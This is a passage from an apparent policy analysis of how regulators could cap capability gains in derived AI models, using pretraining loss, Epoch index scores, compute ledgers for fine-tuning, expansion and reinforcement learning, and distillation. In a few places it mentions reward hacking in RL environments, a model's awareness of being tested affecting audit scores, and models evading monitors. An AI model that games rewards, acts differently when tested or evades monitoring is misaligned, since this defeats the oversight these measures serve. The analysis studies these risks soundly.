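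Loss has advantages for either purpose. Benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but loss still distinguishes models across that whole range. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a sharp fall may be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Loss would also reflect discoveries about pretraining regardless of who made them, and Pachocki thinks that AI systems could produce an avalanche of these as soon as 2027. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

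Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses:

- Developers use different training data and different test text, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It takes no account of advances outside pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows the floor, meaning the loss that would remain because the text itself is partly unpredictable.

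Because the floor is unknown, a limit on the ratio of the two models' losses has no clear meaning. Suppose a parent has a loss of 0.91 and its derived model 0.76. If the floor is 0.3, the derived model has eliminated a quarter of the reducible error. If the floor is 0.6, it has eliminated almost half. A drafter would do better to limit the fall in loss itself. The permitted fall would have to shrink over time, since Pachocki expects small reductions near the floor to bring large gains in intelligence.

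#### Comparing tokenisers

Loss is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens in different ways. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic would appear closer to any fixed limit if losses were compared without adjusting for this.

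Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, with a total error of 200. One divides the text into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token. The other divides it into 400 and has a loss of 0.50. The usual correction is to divide the total error by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens, then divide by ln 2 to convert to bits. Both models then score 0.29 bits per byte. OpenAI staff answered the criticism by saying that such an adjustment was not hard, which seems right, provided that everyone tests on the same text.

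Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison of loss is possible. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own evaluation set, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819. The two companies use the same tokeniser, so no conversion was needed. Few regulators could count on developers sharing a tokeniser, and a developer is unlikely to offer its private code to every competitor.

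Differences in tokeniser and test text are a smaller problem for a growth limit than for an industry-wide one, because a parent and a model fine-tuned from it normally share a tokeniser and the tester can use the same text for both. Tokenisers are still a problem when a student model uses a different one from its teacher, or when a developer changes tokenisers between generations. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

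#### Making the number look worse

To stay within a loss limit, a developer has to report a high loss, which it can do without making a weak product. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give some tokens in the test a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, its average loss would be infinite too.

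That trick would be easy to spot. Kaplan's examples, which 机器之心 recounts, are subtler. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate towards the end of a run, add a second training objective, use a method such as text diffusion that doesn't aim at next-token prediction, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text. All of these can raise the measured loss without harming the model that comes out of reinforcement learning, and some have innocent uses. Customers never see the loss, so a worse figure doesn't hurt the company.

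Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out anything its developer had hidden. They concede that the line between gaming and ordinary engineering may be unclear. Manheim thinks that a base model's loss is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though a developer could easily sabotage it on a known dataset. These positions are compatible. Loss suits voluntary reporting better than a legal limit, because it is hard to distort by accident but easy to distort on purpose.

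Even with honest measurement, a loss limit has another drawback. While the limit holds, researchers will keep finding better ways to train, and the unused discoveries will accumulate. A thief or a rival could use them at once, and the developer could catch up very quickly if the limit were lifted. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and note that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates one. They think the proposal would be good, though less good than others, and would strongly prefer a version that also restricted the accumulation of unused methods.

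### GPT-4o against o3

Most of these difficulties can be fixed, but the neglect of reinforcement learning cannot, and it is a nearly decisive objection for derived models. GPT-4o is a conventional OpenAI model from 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is a reasoning model, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives their losses alongside those of some other models. The scores are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and the figures come from Kaplan's article, as reported by 机器之心.

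| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic losses come from different text and use different units, so they can be compared only within each company. From OpenAI's GPT-4o to its o3, the loss fell by 0.002 while the score on the public index rose by 22 points. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the index, finds that the frontier on the index has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. The 22-point rise therefore equals just under 1.6 years of frontier progress (22 ÷ 14).

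That division mixes two versions of the index, which are not strictly comparable. An independent check uses Ho and colleagues' original scale, on which GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 at its high setting scores 2.51. At 0.55 units a year, that difference amounts to a little over 1.3 years. The gap is well over a year by either calculation.

The nearly identical losses in OpenAI's figures suggest that o3 and GPT-4o share a base model or have very similar ones, which is enough for the argument, though they do not prove that o3 descends from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o were the parent and a rule allowed a derived model to lower its parent's loss by at most 0.01, o3 would have used a fifth of the allowance. GPT-4.5, which had a larger pretraining run, would have exceeded the limit, needing almost three times the allowance, even though it scores 12 points below o3.

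A loss limit would barely constrain a model derived by reinforcement learning, since the limit applies to the loss of the base model, and the derived model starts from the same base. Measuring the finished model's loss instead would not help, because reinforcement learning does not aim to predict ordinary text and may well make the model worse at it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Pachocki's limit would have a similar problem if the whole industry adopted it, because permitting a base model would also permit every model that further training could make from it.

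Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher.

Pretraining has mattered more again in 2026. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November had a lower loss than Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model (0.225 against 0.237), and a higher index score (186.3 against 179.4). But the rise in score that accompanies a given fall in loss is not stable. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in its index scores, according to 机器之心. A drafter therefore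 could not confidently convert a permitted fall in loss into a permitted rise in ability.

#### Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan objects that a cap on loss alone might make models less safe. A developer that could not improve its base model would take a smaller, cheaper one and apply much heavier reinforcement learning. It might even slip ordinary next-token prediction into that stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intense training can teach the model to pursue the score rather than the intended task, and may lead to bad behaviour more widely.

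Kaplan offers some evidence from four Anthropic models that went through this later training at about the same time. In an automated audit where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Scores improved with the size of the base model. Four models from one company is a small sample, and Kaplan accepts that the evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which could explain part of its good score.

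An opposing risk is that monitors will have less reasoning to read. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the monitoring models can improve along with the models they watch. I find neither risk clearly larger on this evidence.

### Test scores

Test scores measure ability directly, so a limit on them covers reinforcement learning, distillation and merging as easily as pretraining. A single benchmark is not enough, because models soon reach the top score. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks on one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

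The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation, in which the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates these values for all models and benchmarks together, choosing those that best fit the scores it has collected. Models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks. If one model has scores on tests 1 and 2 and another has scores on tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 link the two models. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near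 0% or 100% give little information.

The same gap in the index can correspond to very different gains in test scores. Epoch gives two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 127 on the public scale should score about 19% on WeirdML and 2% on ARC-AGI. A model 22 points higher, at 149, should score about 57% and 68%.

#### Why a ratio of index scores means nothing

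The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but could have picked any other pair of numbers. The ratio of two models' scores therefore doesn't measure how much more capable one is than the other. For example, o3's score divided by GPT-4o's is 1.17 on Anthropic's version of the scale and 1.42 on the original scale of Ho and colleagues.

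A rule that uses the index therefore has to limit the difference in points rather than the growth ratio. Fourteen points correspond roughly to a year of recent frontier progress, though this depends on the statistical model. Ten points near the top of the scale may not represent the same practical change as ten points lower down.

The permitted difference also has to be larger than the measurement error. Epoch gives o3 a public score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Its interval for o1-mini is five points wide. If the limit were two or three points, most apparent violations would be noise.

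The choice of index version matters just as much. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the public index in November 2026, a record at the time, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. On Anthropic's internal version it scored 179.4. The 5.4-point difference equals more than four months of frontier progress and arises largely because Anthropic adds hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Epoch also recalculates its index as new results arrive, so an unchanged model's score can change. A rule would have to name a version and freeze it, at least for the comparison between one parent and one derived model.

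#### What an average hides

Ho and colleagues say that no single number can describe a model's abilities. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their index scores predicted. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and the choice of benchmarks also gives some skills more weight than others, since splitting one test into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence.

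This is a serious gap for a limit on derived models, because so much fine-tuning is narrow. The chemistry model in the earlier example doubled its score on one kind of test. If that test were one of the 41 in the index, the overall score might rise by less than the margin of error, and if it were not included, the score might not change. Epoch publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, but a rule about chemical or biological weapons would need its own tests of dangerous capabilities.

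#### Scoring low on purpose

Tests are normally designed for people who want high scores, but a developer facing a limit on growth wants a low score for the derived model or a high one for the parent. Benchmark scores depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and how much computation it may use while answering. A developer could test the parent at high settings and the derived model at low ones, and then sell the derived model at high settings.

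Kaplan argues that an index is nonetheless harder to game than loss. To look weak on tests of useful work, a company must either make its product worse and lose customers, or misreport the results, which an auditor has a fair chance of catching. This argument is persuasive for general ability in a model on public sale, but much less so for models kept for internal use and for skills that few customers pay for. The rule should at least require developers to test the parent and derived model under the same conditions, at the strongest settings they use or offer. Kaplan's own comparison doesn't meet this requirement, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

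### Using the measures together

Kaplan's counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning. Developers would also track a score such as the Epoch index after all training is complete, test directly whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and record how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people remain. Evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to that of employees, would test unreleased models too. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting these evaluators. Developers would also wait for a period before letting a new frontier model help with research.

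That plan is for pacing a few large companies, and parts of it don't apply to a small firm that fine-tunes an open model. A limit on derived models should probably be based mainly on the difference in test scores, since only test scores would have shown the gap between GPT-4o and o3. But a developer can test a model only after making it, so a limit on scores alone could keep the model off the market or out of internal use, but could not prevent its creation.

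Compute can fill part of that gap. A rule could require a developer that plans to add more than a set share of the parent's compute to report this beforehand, test the model at intervals during training, and stop if the scores approach the limit. Measuring loss would also help when the developer resumes pretraining or expands the network, because it can reveal a large improvement in the base model before reinforcement learning turns that improvement into higher scores. It would add almost nothing if the developer uses only reinforcement learning.

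Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, calls restrictions on creating very capable models a fundamentally bad way to slow AI, because developers keep accumulating better algorithms in the meantime, and would prefer caps on compute. This is a strong objection to a plan to slow the whole industry. But a growth limit is meant only to keep an assessment of the parent informative about the model people are using, and it can do that even while research elsewhere continues at full speed.

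## Counting the compute of further training and of enlarging a model

The training compute of a derived model that starts from its parent's weights is the parent's total plus whatever its developers have used since. This sum is a good guide to capability when the developers simply train the same network on more text. It is less reliable when they enlarge the network or use reinforcement learning, because an operation used that way can add far more or far less capability than one used in the parent's pretraining.

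### What belongs in the sum

A recital in the EU's AI Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law) counts computation across all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A developer that uses a model to write practice problems must therefore count the compute used to write the problems as well as to train on them.

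When a developer merges two models derived from the same root model, the root's compute should count only once. If training the root took 10²⁴ FLOP and each of two fine-tuned versions added 10²³ FLOP, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Quantising a model adds almost no compute to its total.

A chain of derivations also needs a fixed starting point. Suppose five developers in turn each add 14% to the compute of the model they received. Each can report a growth ratio of 1.14, but the last model has 1.9 times the compute of the original. It would be safer to measure from the last model that someone assessed than from the immediate parent.

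### The 15% rule for fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos think a rule should ignore most fine-tuning. It typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, sometimes less than 0.01%, and it is too common for a regulator to track. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, over 80,000 of them modified versions of Meta's Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning towards a legal threshold only if, in total, it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They were writing about a 2023 U.S. executive order, since revoked, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations without specifying whether fine-tuning counted.

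Under the exemption, a parent at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could receive 14% more training and reach 1.08 × 10²⁶, yet its official total would not change. California's law, which counts all later training, would cover it. Pistillo and Villalobos write that their rule would bring models trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations within the American threshold. Such a model would need further training worth more than five times its original compute to reach it, so they seem to have used 15% of the threshold instead of 15% of the parent's compute.

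#### Where the 15% comes from

The derivation is in a footnote. Pistillo and Villalobos take the random variation in a model's loss to be about 1%, so a fall of about 2% would be statistically significant. They then assume that loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.15, which means that multiplying compute by some factor divides the loss by that factor to the power 0.15. The compute needed for a 2% fall is

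new compute / old compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the exponent applies to only part of the loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the source of their data, fitted the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss, or floor. Only the other two terms shrink, and when parameters and data grow together they shrink at an exponent of about 0.15.

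The difference is large because most of the loss is irreducible. The same paper introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With the published values, Chinchilla's loss is 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 1.92, and 2% of that is 0.038. Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the data term must account for the whole reduction, falling from 0.142 to 0.104. That takes three times as many tokens, so the developer would need about 200% more compute rather than 14.4%.

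The published values are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected fit has an irreducible loss of 1.82, which leaves even less loss to remove. On that fit, a 2% fall in loss takes about five times the compute if the developer may also enlarge the model, and nearly eight times if it may not. Uncertainty about how the original team counted parameters does not justify the 15% figure, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three ways of counting them and the fit hardly changed.

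The two fits also imply that 15% more training lowers Chinchilla's loss by only 0.2% to 0.3%, and that one-third more, Europe's threshold, lowers it by 0.4% to 0.6%. The 1% noise figure may be too high for this purpose, because a tester can run a parent and its derived model on the same text. Even so, a rule could defend 15% as a convenient cutoff for excluding small jobs, but not as the point where fine-tuning starts to matter.

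#### Parents with long training

The effect of further training also depends on how long the parent was trained. The corrected fit implies that training on more text could lower the loss of a model like Qwen3-8B by only about 1%, so no amount of similar training would lower it by 2%. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the original runs, which used at most 500 billion tokens, but direct experiments support the same conclusion.

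Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, carried out more than 450 training runs on models of up to a billion parameters. They first trained each base model on D₁ tokens, then continued with D₂ tokens of code or mathematics, or enlarged the model and continued with general text. The final loss followed

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

A longer first stage gives the second stage a better start, through the term D₁^(−α₁). But it also reduces the magnitude of the exponent on D₂, so each further token helps less. Liew and Kato suggest that the weights of a heavily trained model are in a steep, sensitive region where further optimisation is difficult.

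This gives some support to the European test, whose threshold rises with the parent's training compute, but the evidence concerns only average loss on text. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved a language model on practical tasks using 0.1% to 1% of its pretraining compute, which is too little to trigger either their rule or the Commission's criterion.

### How developers enlarge a model

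A developer who enlarges a model must decide what to put in the new weights. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) compares four options: copying existing layers or neurons, calculating the new weights from the old ones with a learned formula, setting the new weights to zero, and choosing them at random. Each option works for adding depth (more layers) or width (larger layers).

In the main comparison, the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, enlarged it to 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it on 97.5 billion more tokens. Copying whole layers worked best, speeding up training by 49% compared with training the larger model from scratch. Copying neurons to add width gave no benefit, and adding random new layers slowed training. In a test at 7 billion parameters, the model with copied layers needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that ordinary training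 reached after 300 billion.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, applied expansion to a larger parent that had finished its training. They started from a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters, 2.1 billion of them active for each token, and about 600 billion tokens of training. The work then went as follows:

1. They duplicated each of the 28 layers in place, so that every layer was followed by its own copy. This gave 56 layers and 35 billion parameters.
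2. They trained the enlarged network on 300 billion tokens.
3. They doubled the experts in each layer from 96 to 192, and doubled the number that each token passes through. The result had 70 billion parameters.
4. They trained it on a final 100 billion tokens.

The order of the copied layers matters because the typical size of the weights in a well-trained model rises steadily with depth. Earlier work had usually stacked a second copy of the whole network on top of the first, which interrupts that pattern by placing an early layer directly after a late one. The new experts needed a little random noise, because identical copies would receive identical corrections and never specialise. The final model averaged 64.2% on a set of standard tests, 5.6 points above the original.

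#### How much expansion saves

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion saves 20% to 76% of training compute, and they propose lowering the legal threshold accordingly. For an expanded model, the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 5 × 10²⁴, or to 2 × 10²⁴ on a cautious estimate. The 76% comes from an image model, DeiT-B. The best result for a language model in their list is about 60%. A drafter should distinguish speedups from savings, since papers report both. The 7-billion-parameter model above had a "speedup" of 54.6% (300 ÷ 194 = 1.546) but a saving of 35% (1 − 194 ÷ 300).

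A more serious problem is that a rule could count the same benefit twice. When Wang and colleagues gave every model the same *additional* compute, expanded models did much better. With 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a 6-billion-parameter model trained from scratch reached 38.8% on their tests, while one grown from a fully trained parent half its size reached 48.5%. Most of the advantage disappeared when they compared models with the same *total* compute, including the parent's. The grown models then roughly matched the one trained from scratch or did slightly better, and they did worse if too little compute remained for continued training.

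A growth limit already includes the parent's compute in the total. Multiplying that total to account for the compute saved by enlarging the parent would mostly count the parent's compute a second time.

A developer saves compute overall by planning the expansion from the start and leaving the small model early. In the 7-billion-parameter test, the small model was trained on only 10 billion tokens, and the reported speedup includes that compute. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that a network that gains layers partway through training needs 1.55 times less compute than a standard one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10²¹. They project a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵, a scale almost four orders of magnitude beyond their largest run.

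At least one large commercial model began this way. The Chinese company Meituan trained a 14-layer network on tens of billions of tokens and stacked it into 28 layers to start LongCat-Flash, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). Treating the 14-layer network as a parent would make little sense, since nobody assessed or released it, and any growth ratio measured from it would be enormous. A rule could treat such a run as the training of one root model. If the rule also has an absolute threshold, a correction for planned expansion would be reasonable when applying that threshold.

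#### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

In upcycling, a developer converts a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, into a mixture of experts. The developer copies the feed-forward block in each layer several times to make the experts, adds a router with random weights to choose among them, and continues training. At first every expert gives the same output, so the new model performs exactly as well as its parent. The total parameter count can grow severalfold before any further training.

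Upcycling's advantage over training from scratch is temporary. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) gives a formula for the point at which training from scratch becomes more efficient, which is about 4 billion tokens for a dense parent of one billion parameters. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a test with a parent of the same size, trained on 2 trillion tokens, in which the model trained from scratch caught up only after about 500 billion tokens. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so a rule could not sensibly assign upcycling a standard saving either. It should add the parent's compute in full and count the continued training by active parameters.

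### Extra computation when the model is in use

A developer can also improve a model's answers without training it, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Both methods use more inference compute, the computation a model uses to respond. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert any inference compute above the normal amount into equivalent training compute. They estimate that increasing inference compute by two to three orders of magnitude can replace an increase of about two orders of magnitude in training compute. General ability levels off beyond that point, but in mathematics and coding, five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace three to four more of training compute.

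Their worked example contains an error. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally needs about 10¹¹ FLOP for inference, and its developer raises this to 10¹⁵. They count the increase as three orders of magnitude when it is four, convert it to two orders of training compute, and arrive at 10²⁶ FLOP. Their total may still be about right for general ability, because of the levelling off, but four orders falls between the ranges they give for mathematics and coding.

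The baseline of 10¹¹ FLOP is a bigger problem than the slip, because the rule defines inference compute per request, and such a model needs roughly that much for a single token. A model trained at the usual compute optimum with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 90 billion parameters, and each is used in two operations per token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would therefore take about 1,000 times the baseline. Taken literally, the rule would treat almost every chatbot as if it had a hundred times its real training compute.

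A growth limit can avoid part of this problem, because a user can run the parent for longer too. If a hundred attempts per question help both models equally, the limit does not need to count them. Extra running time matters when further training has taught the derived model to use long reasoning that would not have helped its parent, which is one of the main effects of reinforcement learning.

### Why reinforcement learning is hard to count

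The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token undercounts the compute used in reinforcement learning. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the model's attempts at each task, the updates to its weights and the evaluation of rewards. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes six more. If a second model of the same size grades the attempt, the total is about ten, and a developer that reported only the updates would omit 40% of the compute. It would omit more if it discarded some attempts before training. Many developers do this because the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt earns the same grade.

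Even a complete count is a poor guide to the improvement. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring returns, mainly on mathematics with a model of 8 billion parameters. Their results fit an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of unseen problems that the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run closely predicted the second half.

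The same extra compute therefore has different effects at different points on the curve. If B is 1, doubling the compute from C_mid adds a sixth of the total possible gain, while doubling it from ten times C_mid adds about a twenty-fifth. The ceiling can also move because of changes that would barely affect a count of operations. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

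The curve is also not a safe basis for long-range prediction. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that forecasts in mathematics stay accurate up to about twice the measured compute, and that forecasts for coding and planning are less reliable. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) finds predictable curves for software agents in two video games, but argues that scaling laws do not exist for every environment.

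#### Stronger parents gain more

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how the parent affects the result of further training. They used chess because they could control everything the models had learned. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. Parents with longer pretraining started at a higher level and improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. A billion-parameter language model pretrained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. On easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced moves that the model already preferred, but on hard ones it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never produced.

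Liew and Kato found the reverse for continued pretraining, where further tokens helped less if the parent had been trained for longer. Permitting a smaller share of compute for heavily trained parents would suit reinforcement learning but be needlessly strict for further training on ordinary text. Parent size matters too. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that in experiments by Khatri's team, a much larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

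Further training can use little compute compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, so neither the 15% rule nor the European one-third threshold would have applied to it. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o, while o3 scored only 6.5 points above o1. Other things also changed between those models, but the figures are what one would expect if the first operations spent on reinforcement learning improve a model the most.

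#### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. The paper reviews published results on tool use, prompting, supporting software, choosing among several answers and generating better data. Most of the techniques had a compute-equivalent gain of more than fivefold on the relevant benchmark, and some more than twentyfold. The review includes no new experiments and predates large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

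The same conversion gives a much larger figure for GPT-4o and o3, which are 0.74 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale. Using their estimate of 0.168 for the gain from compute, closing that gap through compute alone would take e^(0.74/0.168), or about 80 times the training compute. This figure is very uncertain because it depends exponentially on the 0.168. It also attributes everything else that OpenAI improved to reinforcement learning.

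A compute-equivalent gain is a test result expressed in operations. A developer cannot know it before training, and it changes with the benchmark. It is still useful alongside a count of actual operations, because a large equivalent gain from few operations is a good reason to test the model again.

### A worked ledger

Suppose an outside company takes a parent the size of Qwen3-8B, duplicates every layer in place to reach about 16 billion parameters, and trains the result in three stages. The parent's figures are real and the rest are invented. In the last stage the model makes 10 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, and a grading model of the same size reads them all.

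| Entry | Calculation | FLOP | Share of parent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's pretraining | 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion | 1.73 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Copying the layers | No training | 0 | 0% |
| Continued pretraining | 6 × 16 billion × 4 trillion | 3.84 × 10²³ | 22.2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 6 × 16 billion × 10 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.06% |
| Reinforcement learning: attempts | 2 × 16 billion × 200 billion | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 0.4% |
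| Reinforcement learning: updates | 6 × 16 billion × 200 billion | 1.92 × 10²² | 1.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: grading | 2 × 16 billion × 200 billion | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 0.4% |
| **Derived model** | | **2.14 × 10²⁴** | **124%** |

The growth ratio is 1.24 for compute and 2 for parameters. The added 24% of compute is above Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% threshold, so all of it would count. It is below the European threshold of one third, so the company would not normally become the model's provider. The total is far below 10²⁵ FLOP. It falls between the two thresholds that Pistillo and Villalobos give for expanded models, just above the cautious one of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and below the ordinary one of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether the model is covered therefore depends on which estimate of the compute saved by expansion the regulator uses.

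Reinforcement learning accounts for less than 2% of the parent's compute, yet it could easily cause most of the improvement on difficult problems. A developer should list its compute separately, because it is hard to notice in a total that includes the much larger amount used for continued pretraining.

Counting inference compute would greatly increase the total. If the parent writes 1,000 tokens for a typical answer and the derived model writes 20,000 with twice the parameters, each of the derived model's answers takes 40 times as much compute. If the conversion rates of Pistillo and Villalobos held for an increase that small, it would be equivalent to 12 to 40 times the training compute. The model's adjusted total would then be between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well past the European threshold. Because this adjustment is so large and uncertain, it should stay out of the sum. The developer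 can report the inference compute per answer next to the ledger, and testers can measure its effect by giving both models the same amount of inference compute.

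## Counting what a distilled model takes from its teacher

When a derived model starts from its parent's weights, a ledger can add the parent's training compute to whatever was used later. But a distilled student may contain none of its teacher's weights, so its developer can truthfully report a small amount of training compute even if most of the model's skill came from a teacher trained with hundreds of times as much. The share of the teacher's compute that a growth limit should count depends on what the student receives from the teacher.

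### Probabilities and text

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the surrounding software then picks one. A developer that runs the teacher itself can train the student on all of those probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the method. In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position is the single token that comes next in the text. In distillation, the teacher's probabilities replace that target:

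loss = −Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The loss is 0.60, and training can lower it to 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student learns from one example that Canberra is right and that Sydney is the most likely mistake. Researchers still disagree about why distillation works so well. Some think the ratios between wrong answers carry useful information, and others think the teacher's probabilities make learning less noisy.

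Outsiders usually get only text. They send the teacher questions, keep the good answers and fine-tune the student on them. Each token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the student needs many more examples to learn the same distribution than if it saw the probabilities directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) adds that the result depends partly on how many outputs the student's developer can obtain and how much compute the developer has.

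The number of examples can still be small. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. The new model therefore had two parents, Qwen for its weights and o1 for its reasoning.

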